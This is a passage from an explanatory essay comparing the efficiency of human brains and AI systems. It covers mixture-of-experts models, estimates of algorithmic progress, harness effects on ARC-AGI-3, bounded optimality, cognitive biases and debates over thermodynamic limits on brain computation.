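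Eight people are too few to establish a general rule, and later results are mixed. In a 2009 review, Aljoscha Neubauer and Andreas Fink found that the pattern appears mainly on easy and moderately difficult tasks, especially in the frontal parts of the brain. On very difficult tasks, more able people often show more brain activity than others. The results also vary with sex, the type of task and how much participants have practised it.

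Effort could explain much of the difference in brain activity between more and less able people. On an easy problem, a less able person may need to concentrate fully, while an abler person may need to concentrate only briefly. On a very hard problem, the less able person may give up while the abler one keeps working. In both cases brain activity would depend on how hard people were trying, so two people with equally efficient brains could have different scans.

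Most studies also measure brain activity over a fixed period, or the change in activity while someone works, rather than the energy used to solve a problem. Suppose one person's brain uses 10 extra units of energy a second and solves a problem in 30 seconds, while another's uses 12 and solves it in 20. The second brain looks less efficient on the scan, but it uses 240 extra units to solve the problem instead of 300. Many later studies measured blood flow or electrical activity, which are only indirect signs of energy use.

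Concentrating uses little extra energy. Most of the brain's consumption continues whether or not a person is concentrating, and a demanding task typically raises it by less than 5 per cent even in the regions most involved. A 5 per cent rise across the whole brain would be about one kilocalorie an hour. Even if more able people used no extra energy on a problem, they would save less in an hour than a single peanut provides. Low energy use on a task may be a sign that a brain is well suited to it, but the saving is too small to explain why greater ability would be an advantage.

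## How AI systems get more from the same computation

AI developers pay for chips and electricity, so they benefit from any design that reaches the same capability with less computation. Some of their methods resemble the brain's. Many language models leave most of their parameters unused at any moment, just as most of the brain's neurons are inactive at any moment.

### Mixture-of-experts layers

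In a mixture-of-experts model, layers contain alternative sub-networks called experts. A small network called the router scores the experts for each token and sends the token to the few with the highest scores. In Mistral Small 4, from the French company Mistral, each token goes to 4 of 128 experts, or 3 per cent. The model has 119 billion parameters and uses about 6 billion of them, or 5 per cent, per token. The share of parameters is higher than the share of experts because every token also passes through other parts of the network.

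Mistral Large 4, released in October 2026, has about 1.05 trillion parameters and uses 49 billion of them, or 4.7 per cent, for each token. Processing a token takes about two operations per parameter used, or about 98 billion in total. A dense model of the same size, which uses every parameter for every token, would need about 2.1 trillion operations, 21 times as many.

The design saves operations but not memory. At two bytes per parameter, Mistral Large 4 takes up 2.1 terabytes. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the model needs at least 27 of them. A dense model with 49 billion parameters would do the same amount of computation per token and fit on two. A company with many users can still use all that memory, because different tokens go to different experts. Someone running the model for one person must also store all trillion parameters, even though the model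 uses only about a twentieth of them for each token.

The saving is also much smaller than 21-fold if we compare models of equal capability, because a dense model with a trillion parameters would usually be more capable than Mistral's model. Gundlach and colleagues, relying on other researchers' results, estimate that a mixture-of-experts model needs about half the training computation of an equally capable dense one. The saving may be larger for factual knowledge, since Li found that knowledge depends more on total parameters than on active ones.

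### Cheaper attention and coarser numbers

A Transformer's attention mechanism compares each token with the earlier ones. This takes about 500,000 comparisons for a text of 1,000 tokens and about 5 billion for one of 100,000, so a text 100 times as long needs 10,000 times as many. Sliding-window attention compares each token only with its most recent predecessors. With a window of 4,096 tokens, the longer text needs about 400 million comparisons, a twelfth as many. Information from further back can still reach a token indirectly, because each layer can carry it one window further, but details may be lost.

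FlashAttention, another method, performs all the comparisons, but in blocks small enough for the chip's fast memory. This avoids writing a huge table of intermediate results to slower memory and reading it back. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) classes it with methods whose results are mathematically identical to those of the slower versions. However, engineers have to adapt the program to each kind of chip. Because the number of operations stays the same, a measure of efficiency that only counts operations would miss this improvement.

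Developers can also store and process each parameter with fewer bits. At 4 bits instead of 16, Mistral Large 4 would fit on seven H100s instead of 27. But 4 bits can represent only 16 values, so the computer has to round each parameter to the nearest one. The food-restricted mice similarly saved energy but became worse at fine distinctions. Moderate rounding seems to do little harm to memory at least, since Allen-Zhu and Li found that models could still store about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter when each parameter had 8 bits.

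### Moving the work elsewhere

Some methods reduce the computation in one part of a system by increasing it in another. In distillation, a small "student" model learns from the outputs of a large "teacher". These outputs can contain more information than ordinary text. If a sentence could continue with "car", "van" or "lorry", the text contains only the word its writer chose, but the teacher can supply a probability for each. The student takes less computation to run than the teacher but is usually less capable. Distillation also requires a trained teacher, so counting only the student's training makes the method look more efficient than it is.

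Retrieval moves knowledge out of the parameters and into a database, which the system searches when it needs a fact. At 2 bits per parameter, storing 100 billion bits of facts takes 50 billion parameters, but the same information fits in 12.5 gigabytes of disk space. Correcting a database is also easier than retraining a model. But the system has to find and read the right passage every time. Reading 5,000 retrieved tokens and then writing a 200-token answer takes about 26 times as much computation as writing the answer alone. The system may also fail to look up a fact because it doesn't recognise that the fact is relevant.

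Test-time scaling lets developers use less computation for training and more for each answer. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation could affect the economy, approximates this trade-off with a power law in which multiplying the computation for an answer by i has the same effect as multiplying training computation by i^(1/m), where m is between 1 and 2. If m is 2, using 100 times as much computation for an answer has the same effect as using ten times as much for training.

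Whether extra training or longer reasoning takes less computation depends on the number of answers. Suppose a model took 10^25 operations to train and uses 10^14 for an ordinary answer. Ten times as much training would add 9 × 10^25 operations once, while 100 times as much reasoning would add about 10^16 operations to every answer. The added computation becomes equal after about nine billion answers, so longer reasoning takes much less computation for hard questions that people seldom ask. However, *GATE* assumes that most methods can shift only one or two orders of magnitude of computation between training and answering, and that no amount of extra reasoning will help with a task that is too complex for the model.

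### Measuring the saving

Researchers usually measure the combined effect of such improvements by how much less computation a newer system needs to match an older one. In 2020 Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, an influential image-recognition network, fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* points out that such results depend on the performance target. An old design can reach an easy target with a little more computation, which makes the newer design look only slightly better, but the old design might need an almost unlimited amount to reach a hard target.

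In *GATE*, this saving lowers the price of effective compute. A dollar of hardware performs H operations a year, each worth S operations under the older methods, so an effective operation costs 1/(H × S) dollars. If H rises by a factor of 1.5 and S by a factor of 3, the price falls by a factor of 4.5. Unlike better chips, which help only those who buy them, better software makes every existing chip more useful.

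To measure S for recent language models, researchers need a scale of capability that covers both weak and strong systems. Most tests cover too narrow a range, because early models fail almost every question and later ones answer almost all of them correctly. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests. Its statistical model estimates a capability for each AI model and a difficulty for each test, and predicts a score of 50 per cent when the two are equal. Because many models took several of the same tests, the method can compare models that have no test in common.

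They then related capability, C, to the number of training operations, F:

C = k log F + b

Here log is the natural logarithm. The slope k determines how much capability rises with computation, and the level b reflects the quality of the algorithms and data. Ho and colleagues estimated k from families of models that differed in size but shared the same training method, and got an average of 0.168. A tenfold increase in computation therefore adds about 0.39 units of capability. At the frontier, b rose by 0.297 units a year, so the computation needed to reach a given capability fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six.

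These units form only an interval scale, but the estimated saving is still a meaningful ratio because it depends only on the ratio between k and the yearly rise in b. Doubling all the capability scores would double both and leave the saving unchanged.

An improvement can raise the whole line or make it steeper. Suppose one improvement adds 0.3 units at every scale, while another raises the slope from 0.168 to 0.20 and has no effect at 10^20 operations.

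| Operations needed with the old design | Saving from a higher line | Saving from a steeper line |
|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | 6 times | 2.1 times |
| 10^24 | 6 times | 4.4 times |
| 10^26 | 6 times | 9.1 times |

If progress raises the line without changing its slope, a university with a small computer saves the same proportion of computation as a large company, but the company saves a larger proportion if progress makes the line steeper. Ho's group assumed a constant slope because they had too few frontier models at widely different scales to test whether it changes.

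### Estimates from twofold to sixtyfold a year

The estimated saving of sixfold a year is very uncertain, largely because the slope, k, is in the exponent. If b rises by 0.3 a year, a slope of 0.20 implies a 4.5-fold saving and a slope of 0.12 implies a 12-fold one. The three families of Meta's Llama models that Ho's group used had slopes of 0.18, 0.20 and 0.12. The full range of estimates was from no saving to 50-fold. Nobody has explained why the newest family had such a low slope.

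Ho's group also tried fitting one slope to all models, which gave a saving of only 2.7-fold a year. This is probably an underestimate. Later models used both more computation and better algorithms, so the fitted slope for computation includes some of the benefit of the algorithms. A third method, comparing models of similar capability directly, gave results from twofold to 400-fold and is very sensitive to individual models. For example, GPT-5 used about a fifth as much training computation as xAI's Grok 4, performed similarly and came out about a month later. Taken at face value, that pair implies a saving of 5^12, or about 244-million-fold, a year.

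*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives one of the highest estimates. It fits a line through the models from 2023 to 2025 that used the least training computation for their capability, and finds that the computation needed to match an existing level of capability fell 16- to 60-fold a year. Unlike most earlier work, it includes improvements in post-training, the stage in which developers refine a model that has already learned from large amounts of text. Some of the reduction may therefore reflect a shift to longer reasoning at answer time. Some may also come from distillation or from developers tuning models to well-known tests.

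| Source | Method | Yearly saving in training computation |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | Adding up known improvements, 2012–2023 | 2.1 times |
| Ho and colleagues | One slope for all models | 2.7 times (1.1 to 6.5) |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Statistical fit to past models, 2012–2023 | About 3 times |
| Ho and colleagues | Slopes within model families | About 6 times (1 to 50) |
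| MIRI | Most efficient models, 2023–2025 | 16 to 60 times |

Over three years, a threefold yearly reduction in the computation needed compounds to 27-fold, and a 60-fold yearly reduction compounds to 216,000-fold. The lower estimates seem better supported for pre-training, the first and usually largest stage of training, because several methods give similar results. They may still be too low for current models, whose capabilities also depend heavily on post-training.

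Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that most of what researchers call algorithmic progress may come from data quality. If so, architecture accounts for only part of the improvement, since the same network can learn more from well-chosen text than from poor text of equal length.

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) attributes much less to shared technical progress. It finds that improvements available to all developers raised efficiency 7.5-fold while computation at the frontier grew almost 5,000-fold. On a logarithmic scale, those improvements account for about one-fifth of the combined increase, whereas in the figures from Ho's group the rise in b accounts for roughly half of the yearly gain at the frontier. The two analyses divide progress differently, however, because the lower figure leaves out methods that only some developers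 have. Those methods matter a great deal, since the computation needed for a given capability varied by a factor of up to 61 between developers.

### How much of the gain depends on scale

Gundlach's group tried to trace the efficiency gains to particular inventions. *Algorithmic progress in language models* had estimated that training became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In experiments with small models, all the improvements the group tested, combined, made training only 7.9 times more efficient than with the LSTM. Multiplying the gains from testing each improvement separately gives 21.7, so their effects partly overlapped.

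The group could explain most of the remaining difference only by assuming that some savings grow with scale. Their extrapolated total saving of 3,360-fold for 2023 is the product of a factor of 352 from replacing the LSTM with an early Transformer, 3.7 from a better balance between model size and data, and 2.6 from everything else they counted. The first two factors grow with scale, and together they make up 88 per cent of the total saving in logarithmic terms. The second grows because developers who followed an early scaling law would have put too much of their extra computation into larger models and too little into data, wasting more as their total computation increased.

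If this is right, some of the measured progress came from larger budgets rather than new ideas. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers trained with ever more computation. The series becomes about 63 per cent more efficient each year relative to LSTMs, because the Transformer's advantage over them grows with scale, but it stays twice as efficient as dense Transformers throughout. A yearly rate of progress therefore means little unless we know which older design was used for comparison.

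The exact shares depend on the extrapolation, and the group did not itself test data, tokenizers (programs that divide text into tokens) or mixture-of-experts models. Its small-scale results suggest that a decade of better algorithms had made training with 10^16 operations about 20 times more efficient by 2023, far less than the headline figure of 22,000 times.

### GPT-5 and GPT-4.5

Each main version of OpenAI's GPT models up to GPT-4 used roughly 100 times as much training computation as the one before, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. But in September 2025, Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* judged that the final training run for GPT-5 had used less computation than the one for GPT-4.5, released earlier that year. GPT-5 still scored higher on the capability scale of Ho's group, at 2.65 compared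 with 2.09 for GPT-4.5. With an unchanged training method and a slope of 0.168, that gain of 0.56 would have taken about 28 times as much computation.

GPT-5 used less computation for training because, according to Epoch AI, OpenAI had concentrated on post-training, where extra computation was bringing larger gains at the time. It also achieved its score at a setting that lets it reason at length before answering, so it did not necessarily use less computation for each answer.

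The saving also disappears if we count all the computation used to develop the model. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI probably used more in total to develop GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, once experiments are included. OpenAI spent about 5 billion dollars on computation for research and development in 2024, and was forecast to spend about 9 billion in 2025. GPT-5 is therefore weak evidence that greater capability had become cheaper to develop, although it is good evidence that capability does not depend only on the size of the final training run.

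### GPT-6 Astra with two kinds of memory

A second case isolates the effect of organisation better, because the model stayed the same. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions, scored on how efficiently a player completes them compared with people. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results with two harnesses, the programs that connect a model to the games. In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses the history when it gets too long.

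| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

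The best result with the Provider Adapter cost 28 per cent less than the best result with the Standard harness. At the same "high" setting, the Provider Adapter scored 99.9 per cent, compared with 54.8 per cent for the Standard harness, at less than half the cost. Prices are only a rough guide to computation, but the Provider Adapter also used 49 per cent fewer tokens where both harnesses solved a game at the same setting.

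More reasoning per move also tended to reduce the total cost, probably because it led to fewer wasted moves. With the Standard harness, the maximum reasoning setting cost just over half as much as the medium one and scored far higher.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains why memory matters so much. OpenAI found that the official harness discarded the private reasoning of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, after every action, so the model had to work out the game again at each move. The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. After OpenAI changed both settings, the model scored 38.3 per cent on the public games, up from 13.3 per cent, and used a sixth as many output tokens.

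OpenAI had an interest in showing its model at its best, but ARC Prize later found a similar effect with Astra on non-public games. ARC Prize still uses the Standard harness to compare developers because it gives every model the same conditions. The higher score better shows what the whole system can do, and the lower one better shows how a model manages with only its own notes. Changing the harness alone brought a large gain at lower cost, and the harness is part of the architecture if architecture means the way resources are organised.

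### The cost of finding improvements

Finding a better design also takes computation. Barnett catalogued 36 pre-training improvements in two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated how many operations the original experiments had used. Excluding experiments that needed hardly any computation, the number of operations grew about 2.5-fold a year. The total computation used was higher, because the published experiments omit most failed attempts and many later tests at larger scale. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that OpenAI used most of its computation in 2024 for experiments, rather than final training runs or serving users.

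Many improvements nevertheless took little computation to discover. A quarter of those in the catalogue required a negligible number of operations, because they were faster ways to calculate the same result. Researchers could have developed about half of the 36 with no more than eight H100 chips. The experiments for the original Transformer paper took about 4 × 10^19 operations on a single machine with eight older chips, less than a three-hundredth of the computation that Gundlach's group assume for training a 2023 model. Yet the Transformer is also the main example of a design whose advantage grows with scale, so developers may need enormous computers to get its full benefit.

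Developers have mostly used the savings to build larger systems. This resembles the Jevons paradox, in which using a resource more efficiently increases its total consumption. Mistral Large 3 has 675 billion parameters and uses 41 billion of them per token (Mistral, 2025). Its successor, Large 4, uses a smaller share of its parameters, but it has 56 per cent more of them and needs 20 per cent more operations per token. Across the industry, the computation used to train the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, even as each operation achieved more, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

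The cost of a fixed task has also fallen. Genewein and colleagues estimate that better hardware and algorithms cut the computing cost of a given AI workload at least fourfold a year. If that continued, work that now costs $1 billion would cost about $250,000 in six years. They add that more advanced systems may need much more computation, and that competition, for example between cyber-attackers and defenders, could force people to use such systems.

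AI systems may themselves find further savings. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models AI research as a set of tasks, some of which AI can do. Greater capability lets AI do more of the tasks, and greater efficiency lets a fixed number of chips do more work on each. In this model, progress keeps accelerating without more chips or researchers only if both improve fast enough. Efficiency gains alone leave progress held back by the tasks that only people can do, while capability gains alone spread the same chips over more tasks.

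For efficiency progress to keep accelerating, each doubling of cumulative research effort must more than double the work a chip can do. Tadepalli estimates that it produces 1.07 doublings, with a plausible range from 0.45 to 2.52, so it is unclear whether this condition holds. Progress kept accelerating in 49 per cent of his simulations. The share was zero among the fifth with the slowest efficiency progress and 85 per cent among the fifth with the fastest. The disagreement over yearly efficiency gains is therefore the largest source of uncertainty in the result. The model counts the computation that runs AI researchers but leaves out the computation for their experiments, which will become a more important limit if Barnett's trend continues.

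## When an architecture is sub-optimal, and whether the human brain is

A design is sub-optimal only compared with something better, and people who disagree about whether the human brain is sub-optimal are often comparing it with different things. The table distinguishes four of these comparisons.

| Standard | How a design falls short of it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited resources | It does worse than a mind with unlimited time and memory | A chess player who cannot examine every possible continuation |
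| The best program for the machine | Another program would do better on the same hardware | A computer that uses a slow method of sorting names |
| The best design, however distant | Every small step towards the better design makes things worse | A factory that can never close for long enough to replace its machines |
| The best design for intelligence | The process that shaped it favoured something else | A guppy with a smaller brain and more offspring |

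Every physical mind does worse than one with unlimited resources. For example, a chess player that found perfect moves by checking every continuation would have to examine more continuations than there are atoms in the observable universe. The brain is sub-optimal by this standard, but so is every machine anyone will ever build. The other three comparisons are more informative.

### The best program for a given machine

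Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian wanted a standard that a real system could meet. In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), they define the bounded-optimal program for a machine M as

l_opt = argmax V(Agent(l, M), E, U), over all programs l in L_M

L_M is the set of programs that M can run, and Agent(l, M) is the behaviour that program l produces on M. E is the environment, U scores what happens in E, and V is the expected score. "Argmax" gives the program with the highest V. A perfectly rational agent would have the highest expected score of any possible behaviour, including behaviour that no program on M could produce in time.

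Their main example is a machine that sorts mail. Suppose each letter drops into a bin after two seconds, whether or not the machine has read the address. A quick program takes one second and sorts 90 per cent of letters correctly. A careful one would sort 99 per cent correctly, but it takes three seconds, so it never finishes in time. If these are the only two programs, the quick one is bounded-optimal despite its errors. On a machine twice as fast, the careful program needs only 1.5 seconds and becomes the better choice.

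Whether the brain is sub-optimal therefore depends on where we draw the line between the machine and the program. If the machine is a number of neurons with a certain speed and energy supply, the wiring and the learning rule are part of the program, much of which evolved. If the machine also includes the inborn wiring, the program is what a person has learned, and someone who learns a better method of long division moves closer to the optimum.

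Exact bounded optimality is hard to prove, so Russell and Subramanian also define a looser version. A program is asymptotically bounded-optimal if, on a machine faster by some constant factor, it does at least as well as any other program does on the original machine, in every sufficiently complex environment. This definition allows a design that always needs three times the computing speed of its best rival, but excludes one whose disadvantage grows without limit, as the LSTM's seemed to against the Transformer.

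### Errors that save effort

Psychologists have applied a similar idea to human mistakes. In *Resource-rational analysis* (2020), Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths propose that people use the mental strategy that best balances expected benefit against the time and effort it takes. A researcher states the problem the mind has to solve, lists the operations available to it and the time and effort each one takes, calculates the best strategy, and compares it with what people do.

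In anchoring, for example, people who estimate a number tend to start from whatever figure comes to mind and adjust it too little. Suppose the starting figure is wrong by 100 units and each step of thought removes a fifth of the remaining error. Thinking takes effort, so suppose also that a step is worth taking only if it removes more than 5 units. The first step removes 20 units and the seventh removes 5.2, but an eighth would remove only 4.2. The best strategy is to stop after seven steps, which leaves an error of about 21 units in the direction of the starting figure. If steps take less effort, so that one is worth taking whenever it removes more than 2 units, it is best to take eleven, which leaves an error of 8.6.

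Lieder, Griffiths and two colleagues tested this prediction in 2018 by varying the penalties for time and errors in an estimation task. People adjusted less when the penalty for time was high and more when the penalty for errors was high. The result matters because the researchers set these penalties themselves. With this method, a researcher who can choose the operations and the penalty for each after seeing the data can make almost any mistake look sensible.

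Such results suggest that some biases are a good use of limited resources, but they do not show that the brain's architecture is optimal. Even if a person used a slow and forgetful brain perfectly, a differently wired brain with the same number of neurons might do better.

### Mental arithmetic and four cards

Yudkowsky holds that the human mind is very far from the best possible design, and his first example is that most people cannot multiply two three-digit numbers in their heads. Multiplying 347 by 682 takes nine single-digit products, which a person has to remember, line up and add. The Intel 4004, a 1971 processor designed for a desk calculator, could do this multiplication with 2,300 transistors, whereas a brain has about 10^14 synapses.

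His second example is the Wason selection task. Four cards show A, K, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. People are asked which cards they must turn over to check the rule that every card with a vowel has an even number on its back. The answer is A and 7, because only a vowel paired with an odd number breaks the rule. Usually no more than about one person in ten gets this right, and many choose A and 4.

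Mike Oaksford and Nick Chater argued in 1994 that this choice is sensible outside the laboratory, where most properties are rare. Suppose we want to know whether a mushroom always makes people ill. Of 1,000 people, 10 ate it, and about 50 are ill for other reasons. Asking a healthy person is the equivalent of turning over the 7, and they will almost always say they did not eat the mushroom, whether or not it is harmful. It is more useful to ask ill people, because about one in six of them will have eaten the mushroom if it always causes illness, compared with about one in a hundred if it is harmless. But the puzzle is only about four cards, so people who apply this everyday strategy to it still get it wrong.

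The content of the rule also matters. In a 1982 experiment, people had to check the rule that anyone drinking beer must be over 19, using cards for a beer drinker, a cola drinker and two ages. About three-quarters chose correctly, although the logic was the same as in the abstract version. People evidently have the resources to solve the problem but fail to apply them when it is abstract.

Yudkowsky admits that no single study proves his point, and that his impression comes from long acquaintance with the field. A list of failures is also a biased sample of what minds do. Cannell concedes in a footnote to *Brain Efficiency* that the case against the brain is quite strong when the task is multiplying large numbers, but he limits his own claims to tasks that mattered in evolution, such as vision. In *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, he doubts that cognitive biases are as serious as Yudkowsky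 believes. He argues that biases did not stop programmers from quickly getting nearly everything possible out of each generation of video-game hardware, and that AI trained on human writing reproduces them. The second point is weak, because a system that imitates people would copy their useless habits along with the useful ones.

The two men agree on the facts about arithmetic. A brain can be excellent at recognising faces and very bad at multiplication, and which task it should be judged by depends on what someone wants a mind to do.

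### Better designs that small steps cannot reach

Natural selection favours changes that help immediately, so it can fail to reach a better design if the intermediate stages are worse. Suppose a design has a fitness of 10, every design one change away has 8, and a design two changes away has 15. An engineer can go straight to the last one, but a population that changes only through improvements stays at 10. The nerve that controls a giraffe's larynx runs down the neck, loops round an artery near the heart and climbs back up, a detour of several metres. The route was short in the giraffe's fish-like ancestors, and no small change has since removed the loop. Selection can sometimes get past such barriers. When a gene is duplicated, for example, one copy can change freely while the other keeps working.

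In *Kluge* (2008), the psychologist Gary Marcus argues that the human mind is full of such leftovers. A kluge is a clumsy solution that works well enough. His main example is memory. A computer stores each item at a known address and can retrieve it exactly, whereas a person retrieves memories through cues, so similar memories interfere with each other. Someone who parks in the same car park every day may remember yesterday's space instead of today's.

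Cue-based memory has advantages too. John Anderson and Lael Schooler found in 1991 that the longer ago a word had last appeared in newspaper headlines, the less likely it was to appear again, following a curve similar to that of human forgetting. A memory that fades with disuse therefore keeps the most useful items easiest to recall. Marcus can answer that a search engine has the advantages of both systems, because it looks items up by cue but stores them at exact addresses. We don't know whether neurons could do the same without unacceptable drawbacks, so memory is a less certain example of sub-optimal design than the giraffe's nerve.

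Cannell disputes another standard example of an apparent mistake that evolution could not undo, the vertebrate eye, in which light has to pass through a layer of nerve cells before it reaches the receptors. He maintains that this arrangement works at least as well as the reverse. He also argues that evolution explored designs for hundreds of millions of years and found similar solutions in several distant lineages, and that AI researchers then arrived at neural networks as well. For instance, artificial networks trained on natural images usually develop edge detectors in their early layers like those in the primary visual cortex.

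Convergence of this kind is good evidence that early vision is well designed. It is weaker evidence about reasoning, which has evolved to a human level only once. AI researchers also took the idea of neural networks from the brain, so the networks' success is not an independent discovery. A reader of *Brain Efficiency* pointed out that even if brains and deep learning are comparably efficient at some task, a third method that nobody has found could be much more efficient than either. The brain probably contains some sub-optimal arrangements that evolution could not replace, but nobody has measured how much they reduce its intelligence.

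### Energy, wires and the laws of physics

Arguments from physics have reached different conclusions about the brain's efficiency. Yudkowsky argued that the brain computes about half a million times less efficiently than thermodynamics allows at its temperature, because a nerve fibre has to pump thousands of ions back across its membrane after each spike. Cannell, who quotes this argument, concludes in *Brain Efficiency* that the brain is about as efficient as any conventional learning machine can be with 10 watts of power.

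Both claims refer to the Landauer limit, the minimum heat released by erasing one bit of information. At room temperature, this is 0.02 electronvolts (eV), where 1 eV is 1.6 × 10^-19 joules. A bit held in place by an energy barrier this small would be unreliable, because random thermal motion could flip it. The probability of a flip falls from about 2 per cent with a barrier of 0.1 eV to less than one in 10^16 with a barrier of 1 eV.

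Cannell makes separate estimates for the brain's wires and synapses. He treats a wire as a row of segments about a nanometre long, each of which loses up to 1 eV as it passes a bit to the next. The brain has about a billion metres of fibre, or 10^18 nanometres, carrying an average of about 10 bits a second. Reliable signalling would therefore take at least about 1 watt.

A synapse in effect multiplies an incoming signal by the strength of the connection. According to Cannell, the more precise synapses have 8 bits of precision, enough to distinguish 256 levels. If a signal consists of N charges that behave randomly, it fluctuates by about the square root of N, so 256 levels require about 256², or 65,000, charges. At 0.1 eV per charge, one multiplication takes about 6,500 eV. The brain performs perhaps 10^14 multiplications a second, which comes to about 0.1 watts.

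*The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, by the pseudonymous DaemonicSigil, gives a far lower minimum. A digital machine could multiply two 8-bit numbers by erasing at most 16 bits, which would take 0.32 eV of energy. The table compares the results.

| What the calculation treats as unavoidable | Power for 10^14 multiplications a second | The brain's 10 watts as a multiple |
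|---|---|---|
| Erasing 16 bits per multiplication | 5 millionths of a watt | 2 million |
| Noisy charges in each synapse | 0.1 watts | 100 |
| Noisy charges and wires that lose 1 eV per nanometre | 1.1 watts | 9 |
| The losses of a graphics chip from 2021 | 300 watts | one-thirtieth |

Every row describes the same brain doing the same work, so most of the disagreement is about which losses a better machine could avoid. *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* makes three objections to Cannell's minimum. First, a reliable bit needs a high energy barrier, but a machine can recover most of that energy when it erases the bit, much as a spring returns the work of compressing it. Second, physics doesn't require a machine to multiply with noisy analogue signals. Third, there is no minimum energy for moving a bit, since a hard drive drifting through space carries its data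 any distance without using energy.

Cannell replied that reversible computers, which recover their energy, may never be practical. He said he had meant the limits of conventional computing, and agreed that he should have stated this more carefully. Expert opinion is consistent with both sides of this exchange. In Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel* (2020), Riedel, a physicist, considers it very unlikely that the brain's computation is anywhere near the Landauer limit, and mentions biological systems that use billions of molecules to communicate about 5 bits. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020) reports that physicists in the field regard logically reversible computation as a non-starter. It also reports a presumption that evolution has highly optimised the brain's energy use, because the brain needs so much energy.

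Wires are the largest item in Cannell's minimum, but Steven Byrnes argues in *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses* that even ordinary metal wires have no such limit. A transistor needs about 500 millivolts to switch reliably, but a wire could carry a clear enough signal at about 0.7 millivolts. Engineers use 500 millivolts for both because it is simple. The energy needed to charge a wire is proportional to the square of the voltage, so using a voltage about 700 times higher than necessary takes about 500,000 times as much energy. Tiny voltage converters or more sensitive switches could in principle let wires run at the lower voltage, though Byrnes does not expect them in commercial chips soon.

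Cannell replied that he regretted calling his limit fundamental, and described it as a trade-off between energy and size. His figures support this weaker claim. The thinnest nerve fibres use about 10^-19 joules per bit per nanometre, while fibres with a fatty insulating layer use about a twentieth of that but take up more room. Chips and brains have ended up with similar trade-offs despite their different materials. Cannell takes this as evidence of a real barrier, while Byrnes considers it a coincidence. Even if Byrnes is right, his remedy is for metal wires, and brains had to evolve with salt water and membranes instead.

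Cannell also argued that the brain could not be smaller without overheating. If it could lose heat only by radiation, 10 watts from a surface of 0.01 square metres would bring it to about 90°C, and a brain a tenth as wide would reach roughly 900°C. Critics replied that blood cools the brain by direct contact, so the formula for radiation hardly applies. One critic calculated that halving a brain's width would halve its power, because its wires would be half as long. Twice as much heat would then pass through each unit of surface, but over half the distance, so the temperature would not change. Cannell objected that shorter wires would not reduce the power used by synapses. If synapses account for half the brain's power, the total falls only to 75 per cent, and three times as much heat passes through each unit of surface. This correction seems right, but his temperature calculation was still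 misleading, and he says little else in his case depends on it.

Cannell argues that a brain limited to 10 watts is better off with an enormous, slow memory than a small, fast one, because energy use rises with speed. A brain that ran a thousand times faster would need about 10 kilowatts. Slow parts also limit the methods a brain can use. A person recognises an object in 0.1 to 1 second, and each stage of processing takes about 10 milliseconds, which leaves time for only 10 to 100 stages. A method that needed 1,000 stages in sequence would take 10 seconds, so the brain could not have evolved to use it for vision, even if it required far fewer operations in total.

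Yudkowsky expects such methods to let a builder with fast chips create intelligence with fewer operations than the brain uses. Cannell answers that computers waste most of their circuitry when they work one step at a time, and that the most successful AI systems are highly parallel. This is persuasive for present systems, but a machine could combine a large parallel processor with a small, fast serial one.

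The brain therefore uses millions of times the thermodynamic minimum energy, and perhaps 10 to 100 times what conventional parts would need for the same operations. The second figure depends on rough estimates, and if the number of synaptic operations were ten times higher, the brain would look more efficient. But every row of the table assumes that the brain needs to do 10^14 multiplications a second, and another reader of *Brain Efficiency* objected that nobody knows how many thinking requires. The brain could perform each operation with almost perfect efficiency and still perform a thousand times more operations than it needs to.

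### A child's supply of words

A child learns from far less language than an AI model does. A child who hears 20,000 words a day will have heard about 95 million by the age of 13. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens, or roughly 11 trillion words, which is more than 100,000 times as many.

Since 2023, the BabyLM challenges have asked researchers to train language models on no more than 100 million words, much of it transcribed speech and writing for children. The tests include choosing the grammatical sentence from pairs such as "the keys to the cabinet are lost" and "the keys to the cabinet is lost". Alex Warstadt and colleagues (2023) report in *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* that the winning models, which used a modified Transformer, did better on these tests than models trained on trillions of words. Most attempts to imitate childhood by starting with simpler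 text brought little or no benefit.

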